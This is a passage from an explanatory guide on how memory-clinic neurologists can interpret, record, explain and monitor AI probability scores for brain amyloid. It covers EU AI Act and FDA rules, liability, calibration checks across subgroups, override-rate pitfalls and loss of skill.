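The missing MRI matters less to this disagreement, because an ordinary MRI cannot show amyloid. It could still reveal strokes or another explanation for the symptoms. Our patient would also need an MRI before starting an anti-amyloid drug, because the drug is more dangerous for people with signs of earlier bleeding in the brain.

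An amyloid PET scan would settle the question. If the scan is correct in 95% of people with amyloid and 95% of people without it, a positive result would raise the probability from 44% to 94%, and a negative one would lower it to 4%. These probabilities lie on opposite sides of the 75% treatment threshold. The four rules would lead the neurologist to different decisions.

| Rule | Probability of amyloid | What the neurologist would do |
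|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | 80% | Consider the drug because of a blood result that kidney disease may have raised |
| Keep her own judgement | 40% | Withhold the drug, and perhaps miss amyloid that a scan would show |
| Average the two | 60% | Withhold the drug, using a figure that still includes the doubtful blood result |
| Obtain a PET scan | 94% or 4% | Discuss treatment if the scan is positive and look for another cause if it is negative |

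If the scan is positive, the MRI could help the neurologist decide whether amyloid explains the symptoms.

### Decisions that can wait

While her judgment and the score still differ, the neurologist can arrange a follow-up visit, repeat the memory test with the patient wearing hearing aids, or treat a possible depression. The patient loses little if one of these steps proves unnecessary.

A score that rests on a doubtful input is not enough to justify a decision whose consequences are hard to reverse. An anti-amyloid drug can cause a serious bleed in the brain, which stopping the infusions won't undo. A diagnosis can be corrected, but by then a patient who believed she had Alzheimer's disease may have retired early, sold her house or stopped driving.

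Waiting also carries a risk, because doctors use these drugs only in the early stages of the disease. A few weeks' delay for a PET scan is unlikely to matter, but if the neurologist waits a year to see whether our patient declines, the disease may have advanced too far for treatment. If the neurologist postpones the decision, she should therefore set a date to revisit it.

### What to write in the record

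A note such as "AI score considered" would tell a colleague almost nothing. She should be able to work out what the neurologist knew, what the tool added and why the neurologist did or did not follow it. For our patient, a useful entry might read:

> Before opening the score, I estimated a 40% chance of amyloid; otherwise, the cause is probably vascular disease. The tool (version 3.2) gives 0.80 for a positive amyloid PET. It used last week's p-tau217 (ALZpath) and last month's memory test, but no MRI. The eGFR is 40, so the p-tau217 result may be falsely high. Without that result, the score is 0.45. I am not starting an anti-amyloid drug for now. I have ordered an MRI and an amyloid PET. If the PET is positive, we will discuss treatment at the visit in six weeks.

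The first estimate should stay in the record even if the neurologist changes her mind, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the score influenced her. She should also record the version number, because an update may change the score for the same results. She should save the explanation as it appeared on the screen, since software that uses random sampling to estimate how much each input contributed to the score may not reproduce it exactly.

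Writing such an entry takes a few minutes. A clinic could shorten this by having the software fill in the version, inputs and dates, so that the neurologist adds only her estimate and reasons. This would also avoid copying errors.

### Explaining the result to the patient

Our patient needs to hear the neurologist's final estimate as well as the computer's score. If she hears only the computer's 80%, she will leave with a figure her own doctor does not believe.

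Natural frequencies, which are counts of people, are often easier to understand than percentages. The neurologist could say: "Think of 100 people with your symptoms, blood result and kidney function. About 44 have amyloid in the brain and 56 do not. A scan can show which group you are probably in." She should refer to the same 100 people throughout the conversation so that the patient can compare the numbers. Mentioning both groups also helps, because "44 have it" sounds more alarming on its own.

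She should then explain that a positive scan does not mean the patient will develop dementia, and that a negative one would not mean the patient's memory problems are imaginary.

Patients may hear "intermediate" as a mild form of the disease. The neurologist can prevent this by comparing the probability before and after the test. In Roche's study, 39 of every 100 participants had amyloid, and so did 38 of every 100 with an intermediate result. The neurologist could therefore say: "We haven't learned anything new from this test. We can repeat it later or do a different one." A patient who reads "likely positive" on a PrecivityAD2 report needs a similar explanation, because only about 58 of every 100 people with that label had amyloid on a PET scan.

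The neurologist should also tell the patient that she used software and what she thought of its score. For our patient, she might say, "A computer program combined your results and gave a higher figure than mine. I think it was misled by your blood test, because kidney disease can raise that result." This shows the patient that a person has examined the score. Some patients worry that this won't happen. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, a 71-year-old man wondered whether doctors would feel pressure to conform to the algorithm. Other participants welcomed AI as a prompt that might remind a doctor of something she had missed.

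### A genetic result the patient did not ask for

An explanation of a score can reveal more than the patient has agreed to learn. Suppose a tool uses *APOE* as an input and prints a list for the patient showing how each input affected her score. She can conclude that she carries the variant linked to Alzheimer's disease if *APOE* raised her score, or that she probably does not if it lowered her score.

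Deleting the line may not help. Suppose the baseline is 0.40, the blood marker contributes 0.15, the memory test contributes 0.10, and the score is 0.80. The visible figures add up to 0.65, so a reader can work out that something else contributed 0.15. A safer printout would show a single combined contribution for age, education and genes. Even a blood test can disclose the genotype, because the laboratory can identify the *APOE* type from the protein in the blood. C2N's first test used this protein as an input.

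The result also concerns the patient's family. If she has two copies of the variant, each of her children has inherited one. If she has one copy, each child has a 50% chance of having inherited it. Our patient's 45-year-old daughter may not want to know this, particularly as she has no symptoms.

Before ordering the test, the neurologist should therefore ask whether the patient wants to know her *APOE* result, and check what will appear in the report and the online patient record. If the patient says no, the clinic can run the tool without *APOE* or withhold the detailed list. She may change her mind if she considers an anti-amyloid drug. Carriers, especially those with two copies, have a higher risk of brain swelling from these drugs, so doctors usually recommend testing before treatment.

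### What patients, care partners and clinicians said

Most people seem to accept software in the memory clinic as long as a doctor remains in charge. *Assessing the Views of Professionals, Patients, and Care Partners* (van Gils, Visser and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 109 clinicians, 50 patients and 46 care partners (relatives or friends who support a patient). Among the patients and care partners, 72% approved of clinicians using a tool for diagnosis and 76% approved of one for predicting the course of the disease. Support was highest, at 80%, for a tool that helps the clinician explain results in everyday language.

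The reservations are more informative than the percentages. A 61-year-old woman with dementia wanted a forecast to plan ahead, but only if it was accurate. One man approved of prognostic tools, while his wife feared that a bleak prediction would make them both depressed at once. A neurologist should therefore ask patients and care partners separately what they want to know.

About four in five clinicians said they would probably or certainly use a diagnostic tool. Nearly half said that being unable to add important information, such as their own observations, was an obstacle. One geriatrician feared getting a result she couldn't use, "such as 64% chance of Alzheimer's disease". Her objection is reasonable if the tool gives only the number, but 64% can be useful to a doctor who knows which decisions it would change.

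These views come from people willing to answer an online survey about computer tools, and the number who declined is unknown. More than half of the patients were highly educated, and only 13 of the 50 had dementia. The questions were about tools in general, so the answers do not show how patients react to their own scores.

The Dutch usability study gave patients a report containing the diagnosis, individual test results, practical advice and sources of further information. Clinicians entered the diagnosis themselves and could add their own text. Most of them valued the report highly, and 73% agreed that the tool made communication more efficient. One said that patients sometimes remember only 5 to 10% of what the doctor tells them at such a consultation. A 73-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease said that the report, in addition to the doctor's explanation, helped her understand her illness.

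Six months later, 78% of the patients and 83% of the care partners who answered wanted their doctor to use the report again. Only 23 of the 43 patients and 15 of the 28 care partners had returned the questionnaire, and some patients could no longer complete it because of cognitive decline. van Gils and colleagues also had no comparison group, so an ordinary letter in plain language might have worked as well. The findings support giving patients a clear written summary but do not show that patients benefit from seeing a probability score or a list of contributions.

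Clinicians also differed in how they used the tool's index. One described it as "a kind of checker" that might prompt them to reconsider a diagnosis. Another often disagreed with its results and blamed incomplete data. Both responses are reasonable if the clinician looks for the reason for each disagreement and tells the patient what it is.

The PROMINENT project is developing similar summaries with Combinostics, the company behind the Dutch prototype. According to Alzheimer Europe (2026), a project partner, the European Commission listed these summaries at an "Exploring" stage of market maturity in February 2026.

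## Overseeing the tool across a clinic: legal duties and monitoring

Doctors can decide carefully about each patient and still not notice that a tool is failing. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.63. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so none could see the overall pattern. A memory clinic that uses probability scores needs someone to collect the results and look for patterns across patients.

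### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider (the company behind a tool) and the deployer (here, the clinic). Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that allow the clinic to interpret the output and that cover the tool's intended purpose, accuracy and known limitations. A neurologist should be able to learn from them whether our patient's 0.80 is the probability of amyloid or of future dementia.

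The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. It requires the provider to enable a competent person to understand the tool's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically, particularly when it informs a decision that a person makes.

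An overseer can't interpret a score properly if the screen doesn't show whether the score includes an MRI. She can't override it if the software lets her close the record only by clicking "agree". The clinic has no stop button for a blood test from an outside laboratory, but she can stop ordering it and tell colleagues to disregard earlier results. The article does not require any particular type of explanation, such as heat maps or Shapley values.

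The AI Act's clause on automation bias may achieve little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for placing the duty mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on a tool's design and setting. A warning in the manual won't help a neurologist who has two minutes to read a score. Awareness is also difficult to enforce, because an inspector can confirm that the warning exists but not that it changed anyone's judgement.

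Article 26 sets out the clinic's duties. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the clinic must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. A junior doctor who understands the tool but isn't allowed to suspend it lacks the authority. The clinic must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the tool, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

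These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. According to Sánchez, these products include most AI-enabled medical devices, and the previous date was 2 August 2027. *From promise to practice* (Shahrizaila and Brinkmann, 2026) still gives the old date because it appeared two weeks before the amendment. Summaries of the new rules also mention 2 December 2027, but that date is for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

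Some of the duties may change before 2028, because the amendment allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The amendment has also weakened the rule on staff training, so organisations now only have to take measures to help their staff understand AI sufficiently, rather than ensure that they do.

### When US law requires a reviewable basis

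In the United States, the main legal question is whether the software counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of this exemption. It replaced a 2022 version and is not legally binding.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives the FDA's explanation of the criteria for exemption. Exempt software must not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory instrument or sensor. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and finished test results, and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

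A tool is therefore exempt from device regulation only if clinicians can review the basis for its output, but many authorised devices do not have to meet this condition. BrainSee analyses MRI scans, so it is a device however well Darmiyan explains it. PrecivityAD2 is also a device, and C2N keeps its algorithm secret. FDA authorisation does not guarantee that a neurologist can trace how a tool produced a score.

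Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the reissued text, lists what clinicians need for an independent review. The manufacturer should state the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The output should show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. The FDA recommends this even for proprietary algorithms. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the clinician wouldn't have time for a review.

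One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its manufacturer discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software still fails, because clinicians can't see exactly which information it considers, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A dementia tool that came with only an AUROC and the size of its training set would fail for the same reasons.

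The FDA has become more permissive about risk scores. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency deleted its 2022 statement that such scores fail the criterion on supporting decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) cautions that this does not make every risk score permissible. The FDA gives the example of software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this software if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It would enforce those rules if the software predicted events within 24 hours or used genetic variants of unproven relevance.

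In another example, software for patients with cognitive impairment may propose a treatment plan based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises it. If the same software also analyses PET images, it remains under FDA oversight.

By analogy, a tool that forecasts dementia from age, memory scores and a p-tau217 result might avoid device regulation. But the FDA generally accepts a test result as ordinary medical information only if the software uses it in line with the test's label. The Elecsys label covers current amyloid, so the result may not qualify when used for a five-year forecast. It is also unclear whether *APOE* status qualifies. One FDA example accepts a patient's recorded *BRCA1* status, a genetic risk factor for breast cancer, but the FDA gives no example for dementia. If a tool does avoid regulation,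 the FDA will not have checked its accuracy, so the clinic's own testing becomes more important.

### Who is liable

It is reasonably clear that clinicians are still responsible when they use a score. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann write that physicians remain accountable for medical decisions with or without AI. How the clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer share responsibility is much less certain.

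Malpractice usually depends on whether a doctor departed from customary care. Sánchez points out that using AI is not yet customary, and declining to use it is not yet negligent. A clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong score, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Clinicians therefore can't rule out liability by always following the score or always overriding it.

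A single wrong score doesn't prove that a tool is defective, because even a well-calibrated tool will give misleading scores for some patients. To show a defect, a lawyer would need evidence from many patients, which a clinic can provide only if it has kept a log.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez. The article advises doctors who accept or reject an output to record a reason other than that the software produced it. This advice is sensible, but we cannot yet tell from the claims how courts will judge such a record.

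### Testing the tool before using it

A clinic should first run the tool silently, calculating scores for consecutive patients without showing clinicians the scores. It can then compare the scores with PET or spinal-fluid results. Because nobody has seen the scores, they can't influence who has a scan or how clinicians judge the patient. The silent period also provides a record of how accurate the clinicians are without the tool.

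The test should include every patient for whom someone would normally request a score, even if the tool fails to produce one. Incomplete data were common in the Dutch usability study. If a clinic tested the tool only on patients with complete data, it would not discover this problem until it started using the tool.

One named person, with a deputy, should be responsible for the results and have the power to suspend the tool. A senior neurologist could do this but would need help from the laboratory and the IT department. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann recommend joint audits by clinicians, IT specialists and experts in AI models. They also recommend a system for reporting near misses, such as a wrong score that a neurologist noticed before it affected treatment.

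Training should prepare staff for the faults they are likely to meet, such as a falsely high p-tau217 in kidney disease. In the trial that Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled physicians who had all completed 20 hours of general AI training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

### Keeping a log and checking subgroups

The log should have one row for each score. Each row should contain the details from the clinician's note and, when it arrives, the PET, spinal-fluid or follow-up result. The log should also include patients for whom the tool gave no answer.

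Every few months, the responsible person can use the log to check calibration, both overall and in groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, education and kidney function. An overall check can hide errors that cancel out. If 100 patients have an average score of 0.60 and 60 of them have amyloid, calibration looks perfect overall, even if the scores are too high in one group and too low in another.

| | Patients | Expected with amyloid | Observed with amyloid |
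|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 80 | 48 | 52 (65%) |
| Kidney disease | 20 | 12 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60 (60%) |

The tool seems to overestimate the probability of amyloid in patients with kidney disease, but 20 patients are too few to be sure. The 95% interval around the observed 40% runs from about 19 to 61%, which just includes the expected 60%. If the clinic collected 60 such patients and 24 had amyloid, the interval would narrow to 28 to 52%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

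Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a clinic examines ten separate groups and the tool is well calibrated in all of them, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the expected rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One unusual result is therefore a reason to collect more data, unless it already has a good explanation, as with kidney disease and p-tau217.

Reference results can take months or years to arrive. A clinic can notice some faults sooner by tracking the share of patients who score above 0.80 each month. If that share jumps from 30% to 50% just after the laboratory changes its assay supplier, the new assay is a more likely cause than a sudden change in the patients.

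### After a change of software or assay

A cleared tool may change after the clinic has tested it. Manufacturers can agree with the FDA on a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the company will check them. The clinic should ask for notice of every update and run its own test before using the new version.

Shahrizaila and Brinkmann suggest keeping a library of known normal and abnormal cases and regularly running them through the tool. If the inputs for 50 stored patients are unchanged, any change in their scores must come from the software. The change may be an improvement, but the manufacturer should be able to explain it. The library should include patients with scores near the cut-offs, because an update can move them from negative to positive while leaving clear cases unaffected.

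This library can't detect a change of assay, because its stored blood values came from the old one. To test a new assay, the laboratory has to split fresh samples and measure one half with the old assay and the other with the new. The clinic can then calculate two scores for each patient and count the patients whose scores fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

A clinic should set rules for suspending the tool before anything goes wrong, because staff may be tempted to explain away faults in software they depend on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which Shahrizaila and Brinkmann describe, requires a plan for errors but does not specify how much deviation is acceptable. A clinic could start with limits like these and adjust them to its own patients.

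| What happens | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| Stored cases receive different scores without an explanation | Suspends the tool for everyone |
| The laboratory changes the assay or collection tube | Withholds scores that use the result until divided samples agree |
| The whole 95% interval for a subgroup lies more than 5 percentage points from its average score | Stops using the tool in that subgroup |
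| A wrong score may have contributed to serious harm | Suspends the tool, reports the event and looks for similar patients |

The clinic also needs to decide how it will work while the tool is suspended, for example by ordering more PET scans. After the suspension, someone should use the log to find earlier patients whose scores had the same fault.

### What a 98% acceptance rate can hide

Sánchez proposes the override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject, as a possible measure of oversight, but warns against using it alone. The rate may be low because clinicians don't examine the outputs, the tool is accurate, the cases are easy, or the software gives clinicians no practical way to disagree. A high rate may only mean that clinicians are tired of the alerts.

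Suppose two clinics each use a tool that labels patients as having amyloid or not. At each clinic, neurologists accept 490 of 500 results, or 98%.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the tool | 12 | 75 |
| Results that neurologists overrode | 10 | 10 |
| Overridden results that were wrong | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong results that neurologists accepted | 3 | 66 |
| Correct final decisions | 496 (99%) | 433 (87%) |

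Clinics A and B have the same acceptance rate, even though Clinic A has a good tool whose errors its neurologists usually caught (9 of 12), while Clinic B has a much worse tool and its neurologists caught only 9 of 75 errors.

Scanning only the disputed patients would not help. Each clinic would scan the ten patients whose results a neurologist had overridden and find that the neurologist was right about nine. Clinic B might take this as evidence of its staff's good judgement and miss the 66 errors among the results they had accepted. If it assumed every accepted result was correct, it would estimate the tool's accuracy at 491 / 500 = 98%, when the true figure is 85%.

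The solution is to check a random sample of accepted results as well. If Clinic B scanned 50 of its 490 patients with accepted results, it would expect to find about seven errors. Scaling up gives an estimate of 7 / 50 × 490 ≈ 69 wrong accepted results. Adding the nine known errors brings the estimate to 78 wrong results and an accuracy of 84%, which is close to the true figure. Pooling all 60 scans would give 44 / 60 = 73%, which is too low because disputed cases are heavily over-represented.

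The same sample in Clinic A would probably contain no errors. That would rule out a problem as large as Clinic B's, but it would not prove the tool perfect, because an error rate of up to about 6% among accepted results could still produce 50 correct ones in a row.

Random checks expose patients to risks, such as radiation from a PET scan, so patients must be free to refuse. If those who refuse differ from those who accept, the estimate will be biased. A clinic can avoid extra tests by using the scans that patients already have before starting an anti-amyloid drug, but nearly all of these patients have high scores. A clinic that used only their scans would find false positives but miss patients whose low scores were wrong.

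### Testing with known wrong cases

Like researchers, a clinic can also plant known errors in a practice session for its staff. The session should use past cases with names removed, so that no patient receives care based on a false score.

A session for eight neurologists might contain 30 cases, ten with a wrong score. In one of these ten, kidney disease has raised the p-tau217, and in another, someone has entered a blood value in the wrong units. Some of the wrong scores should be too low, because a missing warning can mislead people as much as a false one. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

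The 20 correct scores are as important as the wrong ones, because without them a neurologist who rejected every score would look vigilant. The records should also contain enough information for a careful reader to find each fault. If the eight neurologists follow 32 of the 80 wrong scores, the clinic knows that its oversight is weak and can see which faults they missed. It should not use the test to rank them, because each neurologist sees only ten wrong scores. For someone who followed four, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 10% to 70%.

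Participants who know about the test will probably look harder than usual, and an error rate of one case in three is far higher than in practice. The session is therefore better for finding out which errors participants miss than for estimating how often errors are missed in the clinic.

### What post-market monitoring has found so far

BrainSee's required follow-up study has not yet answered the FDA's questions about less educated patients and non-white patients. MedPath's *FDA Approves 7-Year Post-Market Study for BrainSee Alzheimer's Progression Prediction Tool*, based on a company announcement, describes a seven-year study of patients from different ethnic and social backgrounds but gives no results. Darmiyan plans to collect data from community clinics and hospitals and to work with several research centres and cohorts, including ADNI.

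The choice of patients will affect what the study can show. Cohorts such as ADNI can supply years of follow-up quickly, but their volunteers have carefully standardised scans and tests. Data from community clinics would better test how the score performs with blurred scans, incomplete records and patients who have several illnesses. Even these data would not show whether clinicians use the score well unless Darmiyan also recorded their decisions. A clinic that adopts BrainSee now needs to keep its own log rather than wait for the study to finish.

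Published monitoring results are also scarce elsewhere in neurology. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann list several cleared tools for detecting seizures and other EEG abnormalities, along with studies of their accuracy. They give practical advice on audits and test libraries, but it is expert opinion, and they report no results from a laboratory that has followed it over time. No memory clinic appears to have published such results for a dementia score.

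### Loss of skill

If neurologists get used to a score, they may become worse at judging patients without one. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss, the uncontrolled colonoscopy study. It covered 1,443 examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after routine AI use began. The doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but three months is too short to show whether such a loss would last.

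The finding may not apply to memory clinics. Doctors look for growths continuously during a colonoscopy, and a prompt may gradually replace their own attention. A neurologist uses the history, the examination and several tests to estimate the cause of memory loss, and much of that work continues when a score is available. But the QUIP II specialists' final estimates followed the blood score almost exactly. If neurologists stop weighing the other evidence because the score usually determines the diagnosis, they could get out of practice at weighing it.

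Trainees face an additional risk, which Shahrizaila and Brinkmann call mis-skilling. An experienced neurologist may forget something she once knew, but a trainee who learns from a tool's mistakes may never learn it correctly. For example, a trainee might learn to treat a high p-tau217 as proof of Alzheimer's disease even in patients with kidney failure. Supervisors can reduce this risk by asking trainees to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the score and by discussing cases the tool got wrong.

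Sánchez suggests testing unaided performance at regular intervals but notes that nobody knows how often to test. A clinic whose neurologists record an estimate before opening each score already has most of the data it needs. It can compare these estimates with later reference results, again using a random sample of patients, to see whether the estimates become less accurate over the years.

Small changes in neurologists' skill will be hard to detect. If neurologists were right about 75 of 100 patients in the first year and 68 of 100 in the third, the 95% interval for that 7-point fall would range from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 5. Several clinics would need to combine their records to tell a real loss of skill from chance. They would also have to consider whether neurologists make their first estimate less carefully when they know a score is coming.
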